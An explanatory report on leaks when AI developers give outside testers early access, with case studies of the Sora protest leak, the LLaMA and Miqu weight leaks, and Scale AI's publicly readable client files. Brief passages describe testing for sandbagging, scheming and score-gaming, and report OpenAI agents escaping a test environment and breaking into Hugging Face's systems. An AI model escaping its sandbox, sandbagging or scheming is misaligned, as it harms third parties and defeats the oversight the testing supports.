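# Leaks and confidentiality when AI companies use outside testers before release

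## What outside testers receive and how it can get out

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commonly let outside testers try a new model before the public can use it. An outside tester is any person or organisation, not on the developer's staff, that tries out or evaluates its model. Some testers look for dangerous abilities, others attack the safeguards, and others use the product for their own work and report back. Testers usually receive a non-public model, which is a model or version of a model that the developer has not released to the general public.

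Testers with more access can find more, but they can also leak more, deliberately or by accident. Developers manage this risk first through contracts. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep stated information secret, and many also accept publication review, which gives the developer a contractual right to read and approve their findings before publication. These terms bind only the people who sign them and don't prevent theft by outsiders.

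### Who tests, and why

A developer that tests its own model is likely to confirm what it already believes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives this as a main reason for using outside testers, along with their rare expertise. For ChatGPT Agent and later GPT-5, the company asked a panel of specialists to work through their own biological scenarios and score how much the model's guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. An AI company could hire a few such specialists, but it could hardly hire one for every field in which a model might do harm.

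Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it worked with more than 100 external red teamers, people who deliberately attack a system to find out how it fails. According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), they spoke 45 languages between them, represented 29 countries, and had access for several months to snapshots of the model from different stages of training. Each of them therefore knew something that OpenAI had not announced.

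Governments have their own interest in testing, since a model that helps with cyberattacks or pathogens is a matter of national security. Britain has the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and is part of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that CAISSI staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. This arrangement also makes it harder for a developer to know how widely its secrets will be shared within the government.

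The division of labour among testers is easiest to see in a single model. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, OpenAI listed who had examined its o3 model before release:

- The UK institute tested cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous capabilities, along with an early version of the safeguards.
- The US institute tested cyber and biological capabilities.
- METR, a non-profit, measured how well the model acts on its own and whether it games its scoring.
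- Pattern Labs, a security firm that has since taken the name Irregular, tested whether it could attack networks and exploit software flaws.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming and strategic deception.

The practice is far from universal. In the same survey, xAI said that it had commissioned no such tests, and the Chinese developer Zhipu would not name its testers.

Two larger and looser groups, data vendors' contractors and invited users, are barely mentioned in safety reports. Data vendors, such as Scale AI and Mercor, hire contractors to write, label or rate material for AI developers, and sometimes to test their models. Invited users get early access for a particular purpose. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* was an open call for safety researchers that closed in January 2025. The company also gave artists early access to its video generator, Sora. These groups matter for confidentiality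 because a developer probably knows much less about a vendor's contractor than about a researcher at METR.

Since September 2026 developers have also begun to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that until recently outsiders had often seen only the final version of a model shortly before release, too late to catch problems that arise during training or internal use. Anthropic promises its embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported the addition of a team from METR. Four organisations are taking part in a pilot at OpenAI, and Apollo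 Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's share as six people for four months. The depth of this access is still disputed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

The group of outsiders with access is about to grow again. Six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of 4 December carried by The Jerusalem Post. The commitment carries out a voluntary accord with the White House, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors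 to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). It is also unclear who the auditors will be. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing evaluators as too close to the developers. Other candidates include businesses that already evaluate AI systems for clients, such as the defence contractor Booz Allen. Large contractors and consultancies have long experience of keeping clients' secrets, but they also have many clients.

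### What they hold

METR has its own system for classifying the confidential material it holds. For testers in general, a rougher ranking of what they may hold, from least to most sensitive, is enough.

The lowest level of access is use of a nearly finished model. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the tester receives an API key, a secret string that lets a program send it requests. Journalists, enthusiasts and competitors would all like such a key. If a key leaks, most of the harm is commercial, such as a spoiled launch or a forewarned competitor, and ends on release day. But *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that people with only API access have inferred characteristics of a model, extracted pieces of its training data, and distilled it, which means training another model to imitate its answers. If the tester also receives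 log-probabilities, which show the likelihood the model assigned to each next fragment of text, these can reveal its size and architecture.

Testers also often receive several earlier checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. A rival could compare them and learn what each stage of training achieved. An early checkpoint may also lack safety training that the finished product has, so its worst answers could embarrass the developer over faults it has since fixed, or help someone who wants harmful answers.

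A helpful-only model answers every request, including harmful ones, and testers use it to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of o3 had this kind of access. Criminals and terrorists would want such a model, and the public would bear the harm. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a malicious evaluator who uses the model to help with a cyberattack. The risk continues after release, because the public version still refuses harmful requests. Details of the safety classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers, carry a similar risk because an attacker can use them to learn what to get around.

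The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, often hidden from ordinary users. Testers ask for it because it can expose sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse when it detects a test. Competitors would want it for distillation because it contains worked solutions as well as results. A developer worried about rivals would consider a leaked chain of thought more harmful than a leaked helpful-only model, but anybody worried about pathogens would consider it much less harmful.

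Testers also learn what the tests found, when the model will come out, and how the company trained it. Release dates interest rivals and investors but lose their value within weeks. Training details stay useful much longer, since a competitor can copy a method without access to the model. Findings are harder to handle because what the public most needs from testing is to learn when a model is unsafe, but a report that explains how to defeat a safeguard is useful to attackers, and a transcript of a biology test may itself contain dangerous instructions.

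Anthropic says it holds back some safety information because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The second reason can cover a lot of information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), a person with knowledge of past dealings with the developers said that what companies treat as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

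The most sensitive material is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's filters or bans, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Foreign intelligence services, rival companies and well-funded criminals would all want them. Testers seldom get access to them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) reports no known outside access beyond API testing, chains of thought, helpful-only versions, some unpublished documents, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. Testers can study a model's inner workings through an API that leaves the weights on the developer's servers, though Charnock and colleagues warn that deep enough access makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. Tests can also run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that keeps data and code hidden even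 from the machine's operator.

Some tests don't require the sensitive items. Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors with small neural networks and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make, and its access to the model's internals. Extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a model treats two groups differently. Deeper access was decisive in catching a developer who passes off the answer to one question as the answer to another. The models in both tasks were small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so the results are at best a hint about frontier systems. They suggest that a developer could sometimes offer testers more queries instead of more confidential information.

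Testers also have secrets to protect, mainly their test questions, which lose their value if a developer trains on them. Testers can ask for zero data retention, which means the developer does not store what they send or receive. OpenAI offers this on request but told the Future of Life Institute that it is not always possible for new models before release. Zero data retention also leaves the developer with no record of the tester's exchanges to check if an access key is lost or stolen.

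### How it gets out

A leak can involve access, information or model weights. In a leak of access, an unauthorized person uses the model. The developer can cancel the key, which limits the damage to what the intruder has already done or copied. A leak of information cannot be undone, though much of the information matters less over time. A leak of weights is also permanent, and anyone with the file can use all of the model's capabilities.

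The simplest way for confidential material to get out is for a tester to release it deliberately. In November 2024, artists whom OpenAI had invited to try Sora gave the public access to it in protest. An NDA works by threatening consequences, so it does little to deter someone who thinks the cause is worth them, whether that person is an aggrieved artist or a whistleblower with a safety finding.

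Confidential material can also leak by accident. It came to light in 2025 that Scale AI, which works for several large developers, had kept client documents where outsiders could read them. Contracts help prevent accidental leaks only indirectly, by giving a firm a reason to check its own settings.

Thieves can also steal from the tester instead of the developer, as the 2026 breach at Mercor showed. Testers are probably better targets, because a contractor or small non-profit is unlikely to match the security budget of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a tester that serves several developers holds secrets from all of them.

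An insider may pass access on to people whom the developer never approved. The unauthorised use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in 2026 is an example. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who review several companies may also unintentionally carry what they have learned from one to the next. Access logs don't record what evaluators remember. Sources told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals.

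Finally, a model being tested can reach outside systems and harm a company that has never heard of the tester. Tests at Irregular went wrong in this way in 2026. So did one of OpenAI's own, when its agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without supervision, escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Confidentiality then makes it harder for the injured company to find out what happened. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of that breach, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved and had to let OpenAI redact anything non-public from their report. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because it defines a critical safety incident narrowly, around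 death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk.

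## The Sora protest leak of November 2024

In February 2024 OpenAI announced Sora, a model that turns a written description into a short video. Before releasing it to the public in December, OpenAI gave a few hundred artists free access. On 26 November some of those artists put up a web page that let anybody use Sora, along with an open letter accusing OpenAI of exploiting them. OpenAI cut off access about three hours later.

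The artists leaked access to Sora but never had its weights, so OpenAI could stop the leak quickly. When people published the weights of a Meta language model in 2023 and a language model from the French developer Mistral in 2024, neither company could get them back.

### Who had access, and on what terms

More than 300 people in over 60 countries used Sora before its release, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). They sent it more than 500,000 requests over nine months. Most were visual artists, designers and filmmakers, and OpenAI wanted to learn what would make the model useful to people like them. In a separate programme, red teamers from nine countries attacked the safeguards, working through more than 15,000 generations between September and December 2024.

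Some of the artists may not have understood this division of labour. In their open letter, *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had promised to make them "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". Anyone who joined on that understanding could reasonably have expected OpenAI to want criticism.

By OpenAI's account, the artists had few formal duties. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI's Sora video generator appears to have leaked*, a spokesperson said they only had to use Sora "responsibly" and keep confidential details to themselves during development. The spokesperson did not explain what responsible use meant or which details were confidential. This matters because a tester who doesn't know what is secret must either keep quiet about everything or guess.

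At least one artist, the musician André Allen Anjos, had signed an NDA. Anjos, who records as RAC and took no part in the protest, told The Washington Post that most of the artists were "excited about being involved". He could not say much else because of the NDA, according to Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* (2024).

### Three hours on Hugging Face

The protesters, who called themselves Sora PR Puppets, built their page on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and small web applications. When a visitor typed a short description of a scene, the page sent it to OpenAI's servers with the testers' own authentication tokens, which work like API keys. The servers generated the video, and the page displayed it. Visitors didn't need an OpenAI account, and their requests would have looked to the company much like those of an invited artist.

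The AI developer Tibor Blaho confirmed from the page's code that it called OpenAI's Sora API with fixed login data, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). Users could make clips of up to 10 seconds at up to 1080p. Word spread quickly on social media, and there was already a long queue when TechCrunch tried the page.

By 12:01 p.m. Eastern time the page had stopped working. *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, a retrospective statement by Elwes (2024), put the total at 217 videos. OpenAI suspended early access for every artist in the programme, telling Fortune that it had "temporarily paused user access while we look into this" (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). About 20 people were behind the leak, according to a Washington Post report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to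 Sora video generation tool after artists protest*. So roughly 280 artists who had leaked nothing also lost their access.

OpenAI did not explain why it suspended everybody. Perhaps it could not yet tell whose tokens the page was using, or it feared that other testers would put up a second page using their own tokens.

OpenAI probably did not cap the number of requests per account, since the letter described the artists' access as "free and unlimited". A cap might have ended the leak sooner. According to OpenAI's figures, the average artist sent Sora about six requests a day, so 217 videos in three hours from one account would have stood out. The protesters could have avoided a cap by spreading the requests over 20 accounts, though each account would still have been unusually busy.

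Some coverage overstated the leak. Artnet reported that the artists had leaked Sora's code, and The Decoder reported that they had posted a version of the model on Hugging Face. The only code on the page was the protesters' own relay, and Sora itself stayed on OpenAI's servers. Goldman described the leak correctly on the day it happened, noting that a leak of the model's code and weights would have been far more damaging.

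Ending access after three hours did not erase what people had learned. Since February, the public had seen only the demonstration videos that OpenAI chose to release. Rivals could now see what Sora did with prompts from the public. They could also learn from Blaho's reading of the code that Sora had preset styles and several versions, including a faster one labelled "turbo". The speed was news because the original Sora reportedly needed more than ten minutes to make a one-minute clip. This information was useful to competitors only briefly, since OpenAI released Sora 13 days later.

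The leak also posed some risk to the public, because red teamers were still testing the model in November and visitors to the page were using it with unfinished safeguards. The red teamers had found, for instance, that a medical or fantasy setting in the prompt weakened the protections against sexual content until OpenAI added more safeguards. Most of the clips TechCrunch saw did carry OpenAI's visible watermark, so viewers could tell where they came from.

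### The artists' complaints and OpenAI's reply

The protesters were not against AI in art, and pointed out that OpenAI would hardly have invited them if they were. They objected to the way OpenAI ran the programme:

- Hundreds of artists were testing the product and giving feedback without pay, for a company worth $150 billion. A few would win a competition to have their films screened, which was small compensation for the publicity OpenAI received.
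- OpenAI had to approve every video before an artist could share it.
- The real purpose was "art washing", meaning that OpenAI was using artists to persuade the world that Sora was good for art.

OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback or use the tool. It said that hundreds of artists had helped it decide which features and safeguards to work on, and that it would continue to support them with grants and events.

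OpenAI's own account mostly supports the artists on unpaid work. In the system card, published two weeks after the leak, OpenAI said it had used the artists' data for the prompts in its internal safety evaluations, which helped it set the thresholds for its filters. It also credited artists' feedback for its decision to let paying users download videos without the visible watermark. Although the artists had volunteered, their work was useful to OpenAI.

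It is less clear that the artists were exploited. Another tester, in Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024), called the terms "more than fair". The artists had months of free use of a tool that other professionals could not get, and no duty to report bugs or promote the company. The same tester put the price of a subscription with Sora at $200 a month after release, so nine months would have cost $1,800, a little more than the competition's prizes of around $1,500. This suggests that the artists got something in return for their work, although the full subscription price is a generous valuation of an unfinished product.

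The two accounts conflict most directly over approval. The protesters said that OpenAI vetted every video, while the Domus tester reported being free to publish anything that respected intellectual property. Perhaps OpenAI applied the rule unevenly, or relaxed it near the release. It may also have treated any unapproved video from the unreleased model as confidential. In that case, testers who agreed to confidentiality needed permission to publish, and OpenAI could truthfully leave approval off its list of their obligations. OpenAI did not deny the complaint in its statement, so the protesters were probably right about at least some of the artists.

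The charge of art washing is harder to judge because it is a claim about motive. OpenAI did use the artists' work as publicity. In March 2024 it released videos that artists and directors had made with Sora, including a short film by the band Shy Kids (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists*, 2024). The Domus tester was happy with this arrangement, which brought exposure and travel at OpenAI's expense. But the charge is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about unpaid work. If the artists were doing valuable research and development, the programme was more than a publicity exercise. It could have been both, and the protesters might have done better to say so.

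The protesters urged artists to use open-source video generators such as CogVideoX and Mochi 1 instead, but conceded that not everyone has the hardware or skill to run them. The Domus tester agreed with much of the letter but could not support it, because giving up commercial tools would in practice have meant giving up AI video.

### What happened to the leakers, and to Sora

Seventeen artists and groups signed the letter by name, including Jake Elwes and Memo Akten, and other testers signed anonymously. The protesters invited the public to sign too, and Silicon Republic reported that there were more than 600 signatures by the next day. That is about twice the number of people who had ever had early access to Sora, so the total reflects sympathy for the protest but is weak evidence of how many testers shared the grievance.

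The known consequences for the leakers were mild. They lost their access to Sora and, by Elwes's account, any place in OpenAI's future programmes, and they had expected to lose both. There is no sign that OpenAI sued any of them. OpenAI also continued to work with artists, and in March 2025 it hosted an event for early Sora users, which it recorded as *Sora Alpha Artists* (2025).

OpenAI released Sora on 9 December 2024, but not in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. At first, OpenAI did not let most users depict people, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024).

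Sora did not last long as a public product. A social app of the same name went viral in the autumn of 2025 and alarmed Hollywood, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, which was using a lot of scarce computing power when the company wanted to focus on fewer products, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The website and app closed on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the API.

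### Two leaks that nobody could reverse

Two earlier leaks, of models from Meta and Mistral, show how much OpenAI gained by keeping Sora on its own servers. Meta had shared its model with researchers for their own work, and Mistral had supplied its model to early customers. Neither leak came from commissioned testing, but both companies, like OpenAI, had trusted selected outsiders with a model that was not open to everyone.

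Meta began taking applications for access to LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It decided case by case, admitting academics and people from government, civil society and industry laboratories, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. About a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent link to the whole package. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down, and the file remains available as long as a few people keep sharing it.

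Meta tried to contain the leak. It asked websites to remove copies, and told Vice for *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". When GitHub, a site where programmers share code, received Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), it applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, made up of the project Meta had complained about and other users' copies of it. This made LLaMA somewhat harder to find but did not affect the copies people had already downloaded.

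In June 2023 two US senators complained that Meta's vetting and safeguards appeared to have been minimal. They wrote that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). Better vetting might have delayed the leak, but Meta was sending complete copies to researchers around the world, and only one of them had to be careless or unwilling to follow the rules. Meta seemed fairly relaxed about the outcome and said it would not give up its open approach to research, Fortune (2023) reported.

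The Mistral leak followed in January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. People who tried the model found it surprisingly good, and on one benchmark it came close to GPT-4, then the strongest model available. Some people speculated that Mistral had leaked it on purpose. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said the leaker was an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", as quoted by VentureBeat.

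Mensch left a comment under the files on Hugging Face suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and the company had no apparent plans to remove them, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. He did not ask for a takedown, which would have achieved little by then.

OpenAI could end the Sora leak because each new video had to be generated on its servers. Once those servers stopped accepting the artists' tokens, the page could no longer generate videos for anyone with the link. By contrast, a person with a copy of LLaMA or miqu-1-70b can keep running it without anything further from Meta or Mistral.

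This suggests that developers should give testers access through a server whenever the test allows it. Some research can't be done this way because it requires the weights themselves, and Meta wanted to let researchers study and improve the model directly.

### What the watermark could do

Mensch also said that the leaked copy was quantised and watermarked. Quantising a model means storing its weights as shorter, less precise numbers so that it can run on cheaper hardware. A watermark in a weights file is a hidden pattern that lets the developer recognise the file as its own, unlike the visible mark on Sora's videos, which was meant for viewers to notice.

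If Mistral had put a different pattern in each customer's copy, it could have identified the customer from the leaked file. Mensch did not reveal whether Mistral found the source this way. Such a watermark can also serve as evidence in a dispute, and it may deter a leak, but only if the customer's staff know about it beforehand.

Once the file is public, the watermark does not prevent anyone from copying or running it. Within days, somebody had made an "unquantised" version of miqu-1-70b by converting the weights back into longer numbers, and users were looking forward to versions with further training. Such changes alter the weights and may damage the watermark, depending on how the developer designed it.

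Meta had a similar experience when LLaMA leaked. According to Analytics India Magazine, the leaker had left in the files a unique identifier meant for tracing leaks. Yet days later the torrent was still available, and Meta had taken no visible action against the leaker.

Mistral's choice of what to send probably protected it more. The leaked model was an old one that the company had trained in a hurry from Meta's Llama 2 to get its first customers started, and those customers had only a compressed copy. Mistral had better models by the time of the leak, so Mensch could joke about it.

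### Why the NDA did not hold

An NDA relies on testers' fear of the penalties for breaking it. OpenAI could threaten the Sora artists with loss of access, exclusion from later programmes and a lawsuit.

The protesters had accepted the loss of the first two in advance. Elwes described the leak as a decision to "burn their tokens", and for people who thought the programme was exploiting them, leaving was no great sacrifice. Early access was also losing its value. The Domus tester complained that the rebels had enjoyed the benefits for months and pulled out only a few weeks before the release. The tester meant this as a criticism of their sincerity, but it also shows a weakness in using early access as an incentive, because testers give up less by leaking a product as its release approaches.

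The threat of a lawsuit was more serious but not very credible. OpenAI would have been suing unpaid artists who accused it of exploiting artists, and every hearing would have given them another chance to repeat the accusation. Some of the protesters still seemed worried, since they signed anonymously. The group declined to answer when Artnet asked whether they feared repercussions. The NDA may have affected how the anonymous signers leaked more than whether they leaked.

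The protesters' grievance also gave them a reason to think the leak was fair. Many artists believe that AI companies have trained models on their work without permission. Elwes asked why OpenAI's intellectual property should be off limits to artists if theirs wasn't off limits to OpenAI. Someone who reasons this way may well see the NDA as another unfair term imposed by the company.

Most of the testers, including Anjos, kept to the NDA. The Domus tester shared many of the protesters' opinions but valued the travel, the exposure and the association with OpenAI. Testers like these probably stay discreet as much to protect their continuing relationship with the company as because of the contract.

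A developer needs every tester to keep the secret. If each tester has a 1% chance of leaking and they decide independently, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 testers and about 95% with 300. The Sora artists did not decide independently. They drafted and debated their letter together, so a grievance that one tester might have kept private became a joint project. The size of the group also gave them some anonymity, because the page did not show the public whose tokens it was using.

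People may also leak despite an NDA for other reasons. Mensch attributed the Mistral leak to the enthusiasm of a customer's employee, who may never have personally signed anything with Mistral. The LLaMA leaker's motive is unknown, though one of the links that people posted on GitHub came with Meta's application form, which Analytics India Magazine took as a dig at the application process.

OpenAI could have reduced the grievance by paying the artists and telling them clearly what they could publish. Pay would have met one of their main complaints and given them more to lose by leaking. It would not have satisfied an artist who objected to the approval rule, and it would do even less to satisfy a safety tester who believed a developer was hiding a danger to the public. In its reply, OpenAI offered the artists more grants and events, which were worth most to those who still wanted to work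 with the company.

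## Scale AI's publicly readable client documents, 2025

On 24 June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI, one of the largest data vendors, was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Scale routinely shared files with its workers this way, and unintentionally exposed its clients' documents by doing so. Its clients already had a reason to worry about their secrets, because Meta had agreed to buy 49% of Scale less than two weeks earlier.

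Most of this work was labelling and training, not testing. Clients still had to share a lot with Scale, often including proprietary data and prototype products, according to Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a Reuters report.

### What the files contained

Business Insider's reporters interviewed contractors and went through 85 documents, which ran to thousands of pages. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, summarised what they found about each client:

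- **Google:** at least seven confidential instruction manuals. They covered faults in Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, such as its trouble with complex questions, and how contractors should address them.
- **xAI:** details of at least 10 projects. One of them, "Project Xylophone", had 700 prompts for improving the chatbot's conversation on a wide range of topics.
- **Meta:** labelled audio clips for training a chatbot to speak, and standards for how expressive it should sound.

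Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024, so the manuals were probably more than a year old when Business Insider read them. Google had had time to fix many of the faults, so the manuals were less useful to a rival. But their age suggests that Scale did not routinely close public access to files when a project ended. According to *How Meta's $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up* (Nguyen, 2025), most of Scale's contracts required it to delete data on completion. Scale may not have considered instruction manuals to be data.

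Scale also exposed its own contractors. Spreadsheets listed thousands of them by private email address, with labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks". Others recorded disputes over pay and named people whom Scale had banned by mistake. The contractors were arguably worse off than clients such as Google, which can fix a chatbot. A contractor wrongly accused of cheating may never learn who has seen the accusation.

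### Why Scale used open links

The owner of a Google Doc can restrict it to named accounts or let anyone with the link open it without logging in. With the second setting, the owner generally can't tell who has read the document. The link contains a long random string, so strangers can't realistically guess it, but a contractor could forward it to a friend, post it in a forum for people doing the same work, or keep using it after leaving.

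Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files. A prankster or a competitor could have changed the instructions, and contractors might have followed them and produced worse data for the client. Google Docs keeps earlier versions, so Scale could have restored the original if someone had noticed the change.

Contractors told Business Insider that the system was "incredibly janky", but it was fast. A manager could get a new team started by sending one message with open links. If access had been limited to named accounts, someone at Scale would have had to add each worker to each document and remove them when they changed projects.

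Scale may have known little about the people in its large, constantly changing workforce. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, by Landymore, describes an investigation by *Inc.* magazine into Scale's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. A former manager told *Inc.* that there were "no background checks whatsoever". Some people Scale caught submitting gibberish came back by using a VPN, which disguises where a user is connecting from.

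Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Its reply covered the quality of the work it delivered, but not how many unvetted people had read Google's instructions in the meantime. If the former manager was right, Scale did not always know who was behind an account, so limiting access to named accounts would have helped somewhat less. It would still have kept out anyone who had never worked there.

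### Why the codenames failed

Scale gave projects codenames to hide the client's identity from contractors. It called one xAI project "Xylophone" and the Google work that Inc. investigated "Bulba Experts". Contractors could often work out the client anyway. Scale had left Google's branding in some of the files, and contractors told Business Insider that they could sometimes learn who made a chatbot by asking it.

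A careful editor could have caught the logos, but it was harder to stop the chatbots from identifying themselves. A chatbot often learns its name and maker in training or from hidden instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. To keep a codename secret, the developer has to remove or override this information before contractors start work, then check that contractors can't get it by rewording their questions. Scale could not do this by itself because the models belonged to its clients.

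Once one contractor had identified a client, the codename no longer hid that client in any other file on the project, and the contractor could tell colleagues. A codename also doesn't hide a document's contents. A competitor who read that an unnamed chatbot struggled with complex questions would learn less than if they knew it was Bard, but could still copy the instructions for fixing the problem. METR also uses codenames, as one of several precautions.

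### Scale's response

Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had "disabled any user's ability to publicly share documents from Scale-managed systems". None of the three clients commented.

Scale fixed the problem quickly, which suggests that it could have done so much earlier. The fix presumably inconvenienced thousands of contractors, who now needed another way to open their instructions.

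There is no public evidence that a competitor or criminal used the files. Business Insider showed that anyone with a link could read them, which is a serious failure but not theft. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because open links leave little record of who has used them, and even Scale may not be able to find out.

The exposure was also embarrassing because Scale had reassured customers about data security on 18 June, six days before the story appeared. In *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, a post on Scale's blog, Lennon and Levinson (2025) wrote that each customer's data was "securely isolated within our systems". They also cited the company's compliance with the security standards SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP, the last of which the US government uses to approve cloud services.

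Scale may well have met all three standards. An assessor checks particular systems and procedures against a standard, and the assessment may not have covered the project documents. Or an assessor may have looked at them and missed the problem. A client who relied on the certificates would not have learned that its manuals were publicly readable. The client could have found out by asking a contractor for a link and trying it from a private account.

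### Meta's stake in Scale

Meta announced on 12 June 2025 that it would invest $14.3 billion in Scale. The deal gave Meta a 49% non-voting stake, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new "superintelligence" team but stayed on Scale's board. Scale's customers included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, which all competed with Meta.

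This was a confidentiality problem even if nobody leaked anything. Five people told Reuters that Meta's competitors feared that continuing to work with Scale would expose their research priorities and plans. Garrett Lord, chief executive of the competing vendor Handshake, said that a carmaker wouldn't want its competitors in its factory watching how it worked. Lord had an interest in making this comparison because Handshake was winning business from the deal, but it fairly describes the risk to Scale's customers.

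Scale promised that Meta would get no access to its internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. According to Lennon and Levinson, Wang would stay out of daily operations, and rules would require him to withdraw from decisions where he had a conflict of interest. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, wrote that "nothing has changed about our commitment to protecting customer data". He later said Meta had no preferential access to anything, according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025).

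These measures could work reasonably well for new information. A shareholder without votes can't order Scale to hand over a file, and a director who leaves the room doesn't hear the discussion. The measures do much less about what Wang already knew from running the company. Wang still had a duty to keep customers' secrets and could obey it by never mentioning a rival's plans to anyone at Meta, but it is hard to see how Wang could avoid considering those plans when deciding what Meta should build. A few other Scale employees also moved to Meta, which raised the same problem to a lesser degree.

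Lennon and Levinson also assured customers that Meta would be subject to the same protections and restrictions as everyone else. At the time, however, Scale kept client documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could read. A Meta employee with the right link could have read Google's manuals even if Meta had owned no stake in Scale, though there is no sign that one did.

By December 2026 Wang had become chairman of Scale while also serving as Meta's chief AI officer, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). A chairman can still withdraw from sensitive discussions, but a competitor of Meta would probably find this arrangement less reassuring than the original one, in which Scale had compared Wang to any other outside director.

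### Which clients cut back, and why

Four large customers reduced their work with Scale or were reported to be planning to:

- **Google** was the largest. It had spent about $150 million on Scale's services in 2024 and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. According to Reuters' sources, it had been spreading its work among more vendors for over a year, and the Meta deal led it to try to move all its key contracts. Google declined to comment, so it gave no public reason.
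- **OpenAI** confirmed that it was leaving. Its spokesperson said that it had begun winding down the work before the deal because it needed more specialised data than Scale could provide, according to Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*.
- **Microsoft** was backing away, Reuters reported. It declined to comment.
- **xAI** was looking to leave, according to one of Reuters' sources, and did not respond to questions. Three contractors on its Xylophone projects said that their work had stopped since the deal.

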